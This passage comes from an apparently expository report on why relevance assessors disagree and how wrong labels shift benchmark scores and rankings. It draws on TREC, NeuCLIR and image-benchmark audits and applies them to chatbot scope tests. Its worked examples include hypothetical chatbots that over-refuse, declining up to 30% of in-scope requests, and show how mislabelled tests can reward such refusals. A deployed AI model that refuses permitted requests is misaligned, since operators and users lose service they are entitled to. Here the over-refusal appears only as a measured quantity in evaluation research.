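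The best systems, RankZephyr and RankGPT, reach 0.78 to 0.80 when a strong method fetches their candidates. At that level the collection can no longer separate the best systems from the human assessors, or show reliably which of them is better. Parry and colleagues describe test collections as having an expiry date, and suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 might already be overfitted to the original labels, though they knew of no system that scored that high.

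The ceiling is an estimate for one collection with vague queries, and each of the three values has a margin of 0.05 to 0.07. A system could also legitimately exceed it by learning a convention that the original assessors followed consistently but the new ones did not know. A scope test has a similar ceiling, which is the score a second assessor would get against the first one's labels. If that score is 94%, the test cannot show that a chatbot that scores 97% follows the policy better than one that scores 95%.

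### Why the order of systems usually holds

Most disagreements concern borderline documents. In an experiment by Sormunen that Saracevic describes, nine master's students rejudged 5,271 documents from TREC-7 and TREC-8 on a four-point scale. They rejected 25% of the documents that TREC's assessors had accepted and graded another 36% as only marginally relevant. They accepted 1% of the documents that TREC's assessors had rejected. NeuCLIR's assessors most often disagreed over whether a document was irrelevant or merely of little value. This accounted for 87% of their disagreements in Persian, 66% in Russian and 41% in Chinese. Lawrie and colleagues treat both grades as zero when they score systems, so these disagreements do not affect the ranking.

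Averaging over queries removes much of the remaining effect of changing assessors, as in Burgin's experiment. Suppose that a change of assessor typically moves the difference between two systems' scores by 0.2 on a single query, in either direction and independently of other queries. The average difference over n queries then typically moves by 0.2/√n, which is about 0.03 for 49 queries and 0.08 for seven. A lead of 0.05 would usually survive a change of assessor with 49 queries but would often disappear with seven.

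Changing the assessor also tends to move all the systems' scores in the same direction. A strict assessor who accepts half as many documents lowers every system's precision, and the order of the systems changes only if some lose more than others. However, disagreement does not affect all systems quite equally. In *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, the probability that a second assessor would reject a document the first had accepted varied almost twofold depending on how highly the search systems had ranked it.

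### When the order changes

Each of these explanations fails under some conditions. Systems with close scores can swap ranks after a small change in scores, even when tau for the whole list is high. Differences between assessors do not average out when there are few queries, as Wallis and Thom found with seven and the Persian results suggest with eight. Judges who lack expertise can shift the results consistently, and adding queries does not correct this.

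A system tuned to one person's judgments may also lose its lead when another person judges. This has happened where people were closely involved in producing the results. In the interactive task of TREC's Legal Track, teams searched for documents that a lawyer would want in a lawsuit, and the organisers corrected assessors' errors after appeals. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports that these corrections greatly changed the teams' relative scores. Each team had, in effect, applied its own idea of relevance, so its score could rise or fall depending on whether the assessor shared that idea.

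Changing the definition of relevance can have more effect than changing the judge. In a web search experiment that Saracevic reviews, Voorhees asked TREC assessors to separate highly relevant pages from the rest. The systems that were best at finding highly relevant pages were not the best at finding relevant pages in general. Evaluators running a scope test face the same choice with requests that are partly in scope, and models that behave the same way on the clear cases may rank differently depending on how they count these requests.

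### Which conditions apply to scope benchmarks

Like TREC, a scope benchmark has the advantage that many cases are obvious. For example, no assessor will think that a booking assistant should write a poem. If one model answers such requests and another declines them, no reasonable change of labels will reverse their ranking.

This advantage matters little in benchmarks that compare the strongest current models, because those models all handle most obvious requests correctly and have similar scores. Suppose two models face 1,000 requests and behave alike on 950 of them. Relabeling one of those 950 cannot change the gap between their scores, because both models gain a point or both lose one. On the other 50, one model answers and the other declines, so exactly one is right. If model A is right on 30 of them and model B on 20, A leads by one percentage point. Relabeling six of the requests A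 got right would put B ahead by 26 to 24. Contested requests are probably common among those 50, since a request that divides informed people is also likely to divide models.

A more serious weakness is that an operator's own test usually has only one policy. In TREC, an assessor's odd reading of one topic does not affect the labels for other topics. But if an operator's assessor takes "no medical advice" to include preparation instructions, that reading changes the label on every request about fasting, medication and what to wear for a scan. A thousand requests under one policy may therefore average out the assessor's careless mistakes, but not the assessor's interpretation of the policy.

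Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss. If n requests fall into groups of m that share a policy, and the effects of an assessor's reading on two requests in the same group have correlation ρ, the benchmark has about as much averaging power as this many independent requests:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 requests spread evenly over five policies and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about 48.

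Whether the other two conditions apply depends on the benchmark. Crowd workers who label requests for an invented company are bronze judges, and there may be no gold judge to compare them with, because nobody runs the company. A model can also be tuned to the labels. Sreedhar and colleagues' dialogues are used for both training and testing, so a model trained on one part may learn the labellers' conventions as well as how to stay on topic, and both could raise its score on the other part.

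Voorhees's method requires only a record of which requests each model answered and labels from several assessors, so no new chatbot responses are needed. With three assessors and five policies, choosing one assessor's labels for each policy gives 3⁵, or 243, possible sets of labels, few enough to score every model on all of them. However, these sets combine only 15 judgments of a whole policy by one assessor, while Voorhees had 144 such judgments for TREC-4's 48 topics. Even if two models rank in the same order in all 243 sets, a fourth assessor's labels could reverse them.

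## Experiments that vary the instructions, the context and the grading scale

Two people may disagree about a document because of their backgrounds, the instructions they received, what they had just read or how they understood the grades. Repeated judging measures the total disagreement but not how much each cause contributes. To measure that, researchers have to keep the documents the same and change one condition at a time.

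Researchers began experimenting with the instructions, the context and the grading scale in the 1960s. Saracevic (2007) notes that three of the four people who led the main early projects were psychologists, who gave judges a stimulus and recorded the response. Researchers can use this design to show that a condition changes the ratings, but not to learn the judges' reasons.

### Intended use

Cuadra and Katter (1967), in *Opening the Black Box of "Relevance"*, asked 140 people to rate nine abstracts for relevance to several short statements of an information need. The same people then rated the same abstracts against the same statements again, each assuming one of fourteen uses that the reader might have for a document. The assumed use markedly affected the ratings. If the judges were split evenly, each use had only ten, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the assumed use affects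 ratings than of the size of any particular use's effect.

Cuadra and Katter use the term "implicit use orientation" for a judge's attitude to the intended use, and they hoped to learn when one person can accurately simulate another's. Assessors in a scope test have to simulate the operator's. An assessor who pictures the booking assistant as a stand-in for a receptionist may accept the question about fasting before a blood test, while one who pictures it as a calendar that patients can talk to may reject the question.

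Regazzi (1988), in *Performance measures for information retrieval systems*, tested a smaller change. Thirty-two judges rated 16 documents on alcohol studies, four for each of four topics. Half rated each document's relevance to the topic, and half rated its usefulness to them personally. Regazzi found no operational difference between the two. The judges also differed in three other ways (researcher or student, senior or junior, biomedicine or social science), which left about two people in each combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Regazzi concluded that measures of search performance should allow for the judge, the attributes of the document and what the judge learns during the task.

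The two results are compatible. Cuadra and Katter told judges what the documents would be used for, whereas asking whether a document is useful, instead of relevant, leaves the judge to decide what it would be useful for. If the same holds for scope tests, telling assessors to "judge scope, not topic" may achieve little, and describing the tasks the clinic wants the assistant to take over from its receptionists may achieve more.

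People also judge relevance differently as their work progresses. In a study that Saracevic reviews, Vakkari and Hakala followed 11 students who spent a term preparing research proposals. Of the references they retrieved, the students judged 23% relevant at the start, 11% in the middle and 13% at the end, yet the criteria they mentioned changed only slightly. A clinic manager who labels requests before the assistant's launch and again six months later might likewise apply the same policy more strictly the second time.

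### Order and drift

Saracevic concludes from four studies that the order of documents affects judgments. People are more likely to accept a document they see early, though order doesn't seem to matter with only a few documents. In one of these studies, Eisenberg and Barry gave graduate students 15 document descriptions, arranged either from most to least relevant or the reverse.

The relevance of the earlier documents affects ratings, as well as their position. *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) found that people who started with documents of low relevance rated later ones more highly than people who started with moderately or highly relevant ones did. The first documents seem to set a standard for the rest. The fasting question may look like clinic business after a run of requests for poems and football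 scores, but like a medical question after a run of plain bookings.

Language models can show the same effect when they judge several documents in one prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested this on ten queries from the 2019 Deep Learning track, the collection that Parry and colleagues had people judge again. They placed either top-grade or irrelevant passages before passages that the official assessors had given the second-highest grade. When four passages came before the four to be judged, all four models gave lower grades after top-grade passages than after irrelevant ones on most queries. With eight before and eight to be judged, one model (Llama 2 70B) did the opposite. All four models are now several generations old.

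An assessor's judgments can also drift over a long session. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), in *Relatively Relevant*, looked for this in TREC's records, which preserve the order in which assessors saw the documents. They searched for pairs of documents with almost the same text, at least one of them judged relevant, and measured how far apart the two were in the judging order. The pairs that an assessor had judged differently were further apart than the pairs judged the same, which suggests drift, because occasional slips would be equally likely at any distance.

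| Collection | Average distance, judged the same | Average distance, judged differently |
|---|---|---|
| gov2 (US government web pages) | 165 documents | 248 documents |
| wt10g (general web pages) | 207 | 455 |
| TREC-7 and TREC-8 (mostly news) | 63 | 89 |

The drift was greatest between neighbouring grades. In wt10g, pairs in which an assessor had graded one document irrelevant and the other partially relevant were 510 documents apart on average. When the two grades were irrelevant and highly relevant, the average was 221, only slightly more than the 207 for consistently graded pairs.

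Sanderson and colleagues suggest that assessors compare each document with those they remember, and that their standard shifts as they forget the early ones. As support, they found that a greater number of similar documents came between the two members of a pair when the assessor judged both the same way than when the judgments differed. Those similar documents may have reminded the assessor of the earlier decision. They also suggest that assessors expect a certain number of relevant documents, because TREC discards topics with too many or too few, and become stricter after accepting several in a row.

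One test of whether drift affects rankings divided each topic's relevant documents in gov2 into those judged earlier and those judged later, and ranked 60 systems on each half. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.493, compared with an average of 0.752 when the documents were divided at random. About one pair of systems in four changed order, compared with one in eight under the random split. Drift may not account for the whole difference, because most of gov2's ordinary web pages come before most of its PDF files, so the two halves also contain different kinds of document.

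None of this isolates the effect of fatigue. After 400 documents, an assessor is more tired but has also learned more about the topic and forgotten more of the early decisions, and the judging order alone cannot separate these effects. Whichever is responsible, one person who labels 1,000 requests for a scope test in a fixed order may draw the boundary differently by the end.

### Different needs and different thresholds

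Parry and colleagues collected the reasons that the early experiments left out. They asked assessors to write their own narratives, then compared the narratives that two assessors had written for the same query.

The two assessors described in the previous section, who disagreed about types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy, had imagined different searchers and so judged against different needs.

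Agreement was almost as low for the query "is cdg airport in main paris", with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.06 for dysarthria. Here, though, both assessors thought that the searcher wanted to know how far Charles de Gaulle airport is from Paris, and they differed only on how much a passage had to say to count as relevant. Both reserved the top grade for a succinct statement of the distance or travel time, and the next grade for any mention of either. For the grade below that, one assessor accepted passages about the cost of the journey or other aspects of travel, but rejected those that only placed the airport somewhere near Paris. The other required a statement of where the airport is, but accepted a vague one.

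Tests with the same kappa can therefore need different fixes. A sentence about who is asking would have brought the dysarthria assessors closer together, but it would not have helped the airport assessors, who needed a rule for the lowest relevant grade. In the clinic's case, assessors who disagree on whether the assistant replaces a receptionist or a calendar interpret the need differently. Even if they agree that it replaces a receptionist, they may disagree on how much a receptionist can say about fasting before it becomes medical advice.

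A third source of disagreement was how much an assessor may infer. In nine cases, a new assessor gave the top grade to a passage that the original assessor had marked non-relevant. Some of these passages answered a query such as "do goldfish grow" but called the fish only "it" or "they". An assessor could assume that the passage was about goldfish, since a search for goldfish had returned it, or could require the passage to make sense by itself. Some assessors said they took the stricter approach, and others took it without saying so. Chatbot users often write messages that depend on context in the same way, such as "Can I still drink water?", which an assessor can connect to a blood test only by reading the previous turn.

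Background knowledge also mattered. In a pilot study, the assessors could not tell whether "dog day afternoon meaning" referred to the phrase or the film, and those from outside the United States struggled with queries about American subjects. Parry and colleagues therefore let assessors use a search engine.

### Three queries under fixed narratives

Parry and colleagues then tried giving assessors a shared narrative for three queries, those with the lowest, median and highest agreement. They divided the assessors into two groups, gave each group one of two narratives for each query and had both groups judge the same passages. Cohen's kappa was higher for the median query than for the lowest-agreement query, by 24% in one group and 46% in the other. From the median query to the highest-agreement query, it fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other.

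They take this as clear evidence that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, but the percentages are weaker evidence than that. They compare different queries that all had narratives, rather than the same query with and without one. There was also only one query at each level of difficulty, so the effect of difficulty can't be separated from anything peculiar to the dysarthria query. Even a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the benefit of narratives, because a query chosen for having the lowest agreement will tend to show higher agreement the next time, whatever the assessors receive.

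The experiment suggests that judges still disagree a good deal when they share a narrative, since agreement was still lower for the difficult query than for the median one. Parry and colleagues conclude that the largest cause of disagreement is the ambiguity of the query's own wording, regardless of the narrative. An older experiment by Janes, which Saracevic reviews, also found a large difference in agreement between topics. Forty-eight students and librarians judged 20 documents on each of two topics, and agreed with the people who had asked for the information on 57% of the documents for one topic and 72% for the other.

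Parry and colleagues also noticed that assessors with different narratives sometimes agreed well. In each case, the two narratives were similarly detailed and explained both what the searcher wanted and what should count as relevant. To establish how much a narrative helps, an experimenter would need to use dozens of queries and randomly assign assessors to see either the query with its narrative or the query alone.

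### Two grades or more

TREC traditionally judged documents as either relevant or not relevant. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation*, note that a document needed only one sentence pertaining to the request to count as relevant. A system that finds thorough articles can therefore get the same score as one that finds passing mentions.

Sormunen's *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC* (2002) reports the regrading experiment described in the previous section. The experiment's four-point scale separated documents rich in information on the topic (relevant or highly relevant) from those poor in it (marginally relevant). About half of the documents that the new assessors accepted were marginal. An evaluator using their judgments would keep 75 of every 100 documents that TREC had counted as relevant, or 39 if marginal documents were excluded.

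Searchers also treat the marginal documents less consistently. Vakkari and Sormunen (2004) had 26 people search for four TREC topics and compared their choices with relevance grades on a four-level scale. The searchers recognised nearly all the highly relevant documents but only about half of the marginal ones.

Adding grades lowers raw agreement. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa in Parry and colleagues' experiment, across its four groups of queries.

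| Pair of assessors | Four grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original and new | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Two new | 0.19 to 0.27 | 0.34 to 0.47 |

Some of the difference comes from the arithmetic of merging four grades into two. Two assessors who chose the same grade still match after the merge, so merging can raise percent agreement but never lower it. The assessors used four grades throughout, and the two-grade figures come from merging those grades afterwards. The figures therefore do not measure how well the same people would have agreed if asked for a yes or no.

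A poorly defined grade may also lower agreement. In the pilot study, the original assessors had given the second-highest grade to 31% of passages and the highest to 1.5%. The new assessors gave these grades to 11% and 12%, and reported that they were unsure how the two differed. Combining the top two grades brings the shares much closer, at 32% for the original assessors and 23% for the new ones.

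Graded scales lower agreement, but they record where assessors place the boundary. If one assessor labels the fasting question in scope and another labels it out of scope, a yes-or-no scale cannot show whether they disagree strongly or only slightly. With a middle grade, the first assessor might choose "partly in scope", and the operator would know to clarify the boundary. However, the middle of the scale applies to only a minority of items. Saracevic reports that when people can mark relevance anywhere along a line, their marks cluster at the two ends, especially at "not relevant", with few in between.

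Assessors can also work without fixed grades. In magnitude estimation, a method from psychology, they give each item any number they like, as long as the ratios between the numbers reflect how the items compare. One assessor might give 100 to a plain booking request, 50 to the fasting question and 1 to a request for a poem. Another might give them 10, 5 and 0.1. The two sets have the same ratios, so dividing each assessor's numbers by their geometric mean makes them identical. Saracevic considers the method suitable for relevance and perhaps less open to bias than categories, but difficult to explain and analyse. In a scope test, even if assessors agreed that the fasting question was half as much in scope as a booking, the clinic would still face the hard decision of whether to count it as in scope.

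### Scoring with grades

nDCG, the score behind the NeuCLIR and Deep Learning rankings, stems from Järvelin and Kekäläinen's work. In the form now common, a result with grade g at position i contributes its grade divided by a logarithm that grows with the position:

DCG = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

Suppose a query has four passages, graded 3, 2, 1 and 0. System A lists them in the order 1, 2, 3, 0, and system B in the order 3, 2, 1, 0.

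| Position | 1 / log₂(i + 1) | A's grade | A's contribution | B's grade | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 2 | 1.26 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| DCG | | | 3.76 | | 4.76 |

B has the best possible order, so its nDCG is 1. A's nDCG is 3.76/4.76, or 0.79. If every grade above 0 counted as equally relevant, both systems would score 1, because each puts the three relevant passages first. The scores would not show that A's best passage is in third place.

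If a stricter assessor marks each passage one grade lower, with a minimum of 0, A's grades become 0, 1, 2 and 0. A's nDCG falls by 0.17 to 0.62, although its results are the same, and B's stays at 1. B still ranks above A.

The evaluator's choice of weights has a similar effect. Some evaluators replace each grade g with 2ᵍ − 1, so that the top grade is worth 7 instead of 3. With the original grades, this gives A a score of 0.68. A chatbot does not rank users' requests, so nDCG does not apply directly to scope tests. But an evaluator who gives half credit for some responses to partly in-scope requests is also choosing weights, and should expect the absolute score to depend on them.

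### A one-line policy

A system prompt that consists only of "You help patients with their appointments" gives assessors about as little guidance as a search query without a narrative. Zhu and colleagues wrote down a need for each of the 30 short queries in their experiment, and several are not what a stranger would guess. The need behind "jobs" was Steve Jobs, and the one behind "quotes" was how to use quotation marks correctly. An assessor given only the query would have to invent a need, as Parry and colleagues' assessors did. Assessors will likewise invent different intentions for the clinic if they have only the one-line prompt.

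A longer policy will not necessarily produce more agreement. In the one experiment on this that Saracevic cites, Hansen and Karlgren asked 28 people, whose first language was Swedish, to search a newspaper database for several simulated tasks. Longer task descriptions slowed their judgments, but agreement was about the same for every description. They agreed less on documents in English than on those in Swedish, although all were fluent in English.

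Comparing collections does not settle whether narratives improve agreement either. By Parry and colleagues' count, the narratives in Voorhees's study averaged 65 words, while the queries in their own collection averaged eight words and had no narrative. Yet on a two-grade scale, their new judgments overlapped with the original ones more than the two sets of TREC-6 judgments did with each other. The documents, assessors and overlap formula all differed, so this does not show that narratives reduce agreement. But it also does not support the idea that a longer statement of the need is enough to make people agree.

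The content of the added words probably matters more than their number. If the clinic added 60 words about its history and the friendly tone it wants, assessors would disagree about fasting as much as before. Saying that the assistant does what a receptionist does on the phone would help assessors who had pictured a calendar. For those who differ only on the threshold, the policy would have to state it, for example: "Pass on the standard preparation instructions, but do not adapt them to a patient's condition." For search, Parry and colleagues similarly propose defining the grades separately for each query.

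Even this sentence leaves room for interpretation, as when a patient with diabetes asks whether the standard instructions apply. Zhu and colleagues let assessors answer that they did not have enough information to decide, so they would not have to guess. In a scope test, assessors could use that option when the policy does not settle the question and the operator has to. They could then reserve "partly in scope" for cases where the policy clearly allows part of what the patient asks and excludes the rest.

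## Calculations and simulations of how wrong labels move scores and rankings

No matter how carefully an operator writes its policy, assessors will get some scope labels wrong, if only because they rush. A scope label is wrong if the operator would reverse it after looking at the request. When researchers had documents judged again, the ranking of systems usually stayed the same, but each experiment covered only particular systems and judges. A short calculation gives the share of wrong labels at which any two chatbots would swap ranks.

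### In-scope requests labelled out of scope

Suppose that a fraction e of the requests labelled out of scope are in fact in scope. A model declines genuinely out-of-scope requests at rate r and in-scope requests at rate f, its true over-refusal rate. An evaluator who trusts the labels will find that the model declines this share of the supposedly out-of-scope requests:

measured refusal rate = (1 − e)r + ef = r − e(r − f)

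Wrong labels lower a model's score more the better it distinguishes in-scope from out-of-scope requests. Suppose model A declines 96% of out-of-scope requests and 2% of in-scope ones, while model B declines 93% and 30%. A is better on both counts, but its measured refusal rate falls faster than B's as more in-scope requests are mislabeled as out-of-scope.

| Labels wrong (e) | Model A | Model B |
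|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| 20% | 77.2% | 80.4% |

B overtakes A when e exceeds:

e* = (r_A − r_B) / [(r_A − r_B) + (f_B − f_A)] = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.28) ≈ 9.7%

B gains because it wrongly declines 30% of in-scope requests, and each of those refusals counts as a success if the request is mislabelled as out of scope. Such errors favour whichever model refuses more.

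When out-of-scope requests are rare, a few mistakes can make one in ten out-of-scope labels wrong. Suppose 110 of 1,000 requests are actually out of scope, the same share as in Sreedhar and colleagues' dialogues. If an assessor labels all 110 correctly but also labels 12 in-scope requests as out of scope, e is 12/122, or 9.8%, which is enough to put B ahead. In a test with 500 requests of each kind, it would take 54 such mistakes.

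The calculation assumes that models decline the mislabelled requests at their usual rate for in-scope requests. The actual rate may well be higher, since a request that looks medical to an assessor can also look medical to a model. If A declined 30% of the mislabelled requests and B declined 80%, B would overtake A at 5.7% instead of 9.7%. If both declined the same share, A would stay ahead.

### Out-of-scope requests labelled in scope

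The opposite mistake distorts the over-refusal rate. If a fraction w of the requests labelled in scope are in fact out of scope, then:

measured over-refusal rate = (1 − w)f + wr = f + w(r − f)

A model that correctly declines the mislabelled requests appears to over-refuse. With 5% of these labels wrong, A's measured over-refusal rate rises from 2% to 6.7%, and B's from 30% to 33.2%. The ranking of A and B would reverse only if w exceeded 90%. But a clinic that accepts at most 5% over-refusal would reject A, whose true rate is 2%.

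Wrong labels reverse the ranking more easily when A is compared with a permissive model. Suppose model C declines 80% of out-of-scope requests and 3% of in-scope ones, so that A is again better on both measures. C's measured over-refusal rate drops below A's once w exceeds 0.01/(0.01 + 0.16), or 5.9%, because C answers more of the out-of-scope requests that were mislabeled as in-scope.

### Random errors and errors correlated with behaviour

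If wrong labels fall on requests at random, they shrink the differences in overall accuracy between models. Suppose each label has the same probability q of being wrong, whatever the request. A model with true accuracy a then has an expected measured accuracy of:

(1 − q)a + q(1 − a) = q + (1 − 2q)a

If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the expected gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2q. With 10% of labels wrong, a lead of 3 percentage points becomes 2.4, and an evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many requests to detect it as reliably. The expected order reverses only if more than half the labels are wrong.

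Separate rates lack this protection. B would overtake A on the out-of-scope requests even if an assessor chose by lottery which in-scope requests to mislabel, because that rate gives credit only for refusing. Subtracting the measured over-refusal rate from the measured refusal rate restores the protection:

[(1 − e)r + ef] − [(1 − w)f + wr] = (1 − e − w)(r − f)

Wrong labels shrink every model's difference by the same factor, so model A (true difference 0.94) stays ahead of model B (0.63) as long as e + w < 1.

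This result holds only if models treat a mislabelled request like any other request of its kind. Otherwise, the errors are correlated with the models' behaviour, and a small number can reverse the ranking on any of these scores. Suppose A is truly right on 950 of 1,000 requests and B on 940, and that 40 labels are wrong. If A's responses match 10 of the wrong labels and B's match 30, A is scored as right on 930 requests and B on 960. A's true lead of 1 percentage point becomes a deficit of 3. The same number of random errors would have cut the lead to 0.92 points.

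Such a correlation could arise because the model was trained on the same assessors' labels, but it could also arise without that training. For example, an assessor who skims may mark everything that mentions a blood test as medical, and a cautious model may do the same.

### Scores near the top of the scale

As models improve, wrong labels account for more of their apparent failures. If a model's true failure rate is u and its behaviour is unrelated to the labelling errors, the share of its measured failures that come from wrong labels is:

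q(1 − u) / [q(1 − u) + (1 − q)u]

The table shows the effect when 3% of labels are wrong.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of measured failures due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.8% | 11% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 37% |
| 3% | 5.8% | 50% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 75% |

If 3% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 97%, and a model can score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. A developer who cuts the true failure rate from 3% to 1% has removed two-thirds of the failures, but sees the measured failure rate drop by only one-third. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in Arabic, to about 96%.

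Evaluators often respond to high scores by building a harder test from the items that models failed. If half of those failures come from wrong labels, half of the new test will be mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines this problem in image benchmarks and recalculates the scores of 103 models after correcting labels. On ImageNet-A, one of these benchmarks, the corrections changed the best model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and barely changed the rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.99 between old and new). These small changes don't prove that the labels were sound, because the corrections came from automated judges, which missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found in that benchmark.

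### Simulated assessors

Researchers can use simulations to test many patterns of error without hiring anyone. They start with a set of judgments, treat them as true, change some according to a rule and rank the systems again.

*The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) simulated assessor errors in TREC's Million Query track, which used many queries with few judgments each. The simulated assessors included optimists, who accept too many documents, pessimists, who accept too few, and people who tire as they work. Systematic errors left the averages robust but could change the ranking of systems considerably. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, which cites the study as related work, reports that conservative assessors kept rankings stable and liberal ones disrupted them.

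The scarcity of relevant documents helps explain the difference. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are relevant. A liberal assessor who accepts all 50 and a tenth of the others ends up with 145 documents, about two-thirds of them irrelevant. A conservative assessor who accepts only half of the relevant ones ends up with 25, all of them relevant, and systems can still be compared by how well they find those 25.

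In a scope test, the rare label is usually "out of scope", so a conservative assessor hesitates to apply it. If 110 of 1,000 requests are out of scope, an assessor who wrongly labels 20 others out of scope makes 15% of the out-of-scope labels wrong, while one who misses 20 of the 110 makes only 2% of the in-scope labels wrong.

However, conservative labels are less suitable for measuring absolute rates. Li and Smucker (2014), in *Tolerance of Effectiveness Measures to Relevance Judging Errors*, simulated errors in two TREC collections and compared several measures. For average precision and nDCG, conservative judging best preserved the order of systems, but more liberal judging gave scores closer to the true ones. For precision in the first ten results, neutral judging best preserved the order. The best kind of assessor therefore depends on the measure and on whether the evaluator wants a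 ranking or a score. In a scope test, an assessor who labels only the most obvious requests out of scope will probably make every chatbot look better at declining than it is, because the count leaves out the harder requests.

Assessors' conservatism still matters when their labels are combined. In *Evaluating Information Retrieval Systems With Multiple Non-Expert Assessors*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Li also found conservative assessors preferable for ranking systems. How conservative the combined labels were depended on both the individual assessors and the standard of relevance.

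### Assumptions about where the errors fall

The simplest simulations change every label of a given kind with the same probability. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* tested that assumption against the judgments of a real second assessor from TREC-4. One simulation gave each topic two fixed probabilities, one for relevant documents and one for irrelevant ones. Another let the probability depend on how highly the search systems had ranked a document, because the second assessor was more likely to judge highly ranked documents relevant. Each simulation produced 1,000 sets of judgments. The table compares the rankings and scores from these simulations with those from the second assessor's judgments.

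| Probability of changing a judgment | Documents used to estimate it | Mean Kendall's tau | Typical error in a system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed within each topic | All that were judged twice | 0.919 | 0.114 |
| Depends on the document's rank | All that were judged twice | 0.867 | 0.015 |
| Fixed within each topic | 40 per topic | 0.779 | 0.162 |
| Depends on the document's rank | 40 per topic | 0.867 | 0.018 |

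With fixed probabilities, the simulated scores were half the real ones or less, but they fell by similar amounts for every system, so the systems stayed in the same order. Making the probability depend on rank gave far more accurate scores but a less accurate order. Documents that many systems return get a high combined rank, so this simulation raised the scores of systems that resembled one another and lowered those of unusual ones. Neither simulation could fully replace the second assessor. The results from 40 documents per topic suggest that in a small audit, an evaluator who estimates one error rate from a few labels and applies it everywhere may get both the scores and the order wrong.

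More recently, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests language models on safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries, used the simplest method, randomly reversing an automated judge's labels. It ran 1,000 simulations at the error rates observed in validation, and further simulations at higher rates. The new rankings had mean Spearman correlations (correlations between the models' ranks in two lists) of 0.933 to 0.975 with the originals. *XL-SafetyBench* presents this as evidence of robustness to random errors that does not rule out systematic bias. Stable rankings were likely because random errors shrink the differences between models without reversing them.

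Real disagreement over labels also concentrates on borderline items, where models are most likely to differ. In the earlier example, two models differed on only 50 of 1,000 requests, with A right on 30 of them and B on 20. If 30 wrong labels fall at random across all 1,000 requests, typically only one or two are among those 50, and the chance that B moves ahead is below one in a thousand. If 15 of the 30 wrong labels fall at random among the 50, B's chance of moving ahead is about one in six, although the overall error rate is still 3%.

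Another assumption is that errors are independent, but one misreading of a policy affects every related request. A more realistic simulation would change whole groups of labels at once, based on how assessors actually interpret the policy.

### Image benchmarks with corrected labels

Correcting real errors avoids these assumptions. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A trained model first flagged items whose labels conflicted with its predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item (only a sample in the two largest sets), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it. The workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged items on average. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across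 the test sets and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches).

For ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the workers confirmed errors in 5.8% of the 50,000 test images. Experts later checked some of the images the model had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which suggests a true rate nearer 20%. Most of these problem images fitted two classes, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had one clearly better label.

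Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models on the full ImageNet test, but it drastically changed their ranking on the 1,428 images where workers agreed on a different label. The table gives three models' ranks on this subset.

| Model | Rank by original labels | Rank by corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 1 | 29 |
| Xception | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-18 | 34 | 1 |

Part of this reversal is automatic, because a prediction cannot match both the original label and the corrected one. A model that matches more of the original labels therefore has fewer chances to match the corrected ones. This does not explain why NASNet, a large and accurate model, matched the wrong labels more often than the small ResNet-18 did. Northcutt and colleagues found that the labeling mistakes were mainly systematic, and they suggest that larger models learn such patterns more closely. They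 did not establish whether the models learned the patterns in training or whether developers chose designs that scored well on the flawed test.

The method for finding the errors may also exaggerate the reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet images, and workers compared the original label with the one it suggested. The subset therefore consists of images for which a ResNet-50 predicted a plausible alternative to the original label, which probably favors other models of the same family.

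Northcutt and colleagues also calculated what would happen if such images were more common. They removed correctly labelled images at random, so that the 1,428 made up a growing share of the test, and scored the models on corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%. Anyone using the original labels would still have picked ResNet-50. A scope test of mostly contested requests could likewise rank the wrong chatbot first, even if the same labelling habits do little harm in a test of mostly obvious ones.

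### Audits of language-model benchmarks

Recent audits have found similar error rates in benchmarks for language models. *Jais 3* cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues (2025) that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects, contain errors. Accounting for the errors can change how models rank in the subjects that have the most. In its own audit of 15 Arabic benchmark sets, the Jais team removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share ranged from 0.6% in a set of cultural questions to 18.2% in a medical one.

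The team reviewed every item that at least one of several strong models had answered incorrectly. This finds bad items efficiently but misses those on which every strong model agrees with a wrong key. Similarly, an audit of a scope test that reviewed only apparent failures would find wrong labels that lowered the models' scores, but it would miss in-scope requests that an assessor had labelled out of scope and every model had declined. The models would keep the points they had wrongly received for declining those requests.

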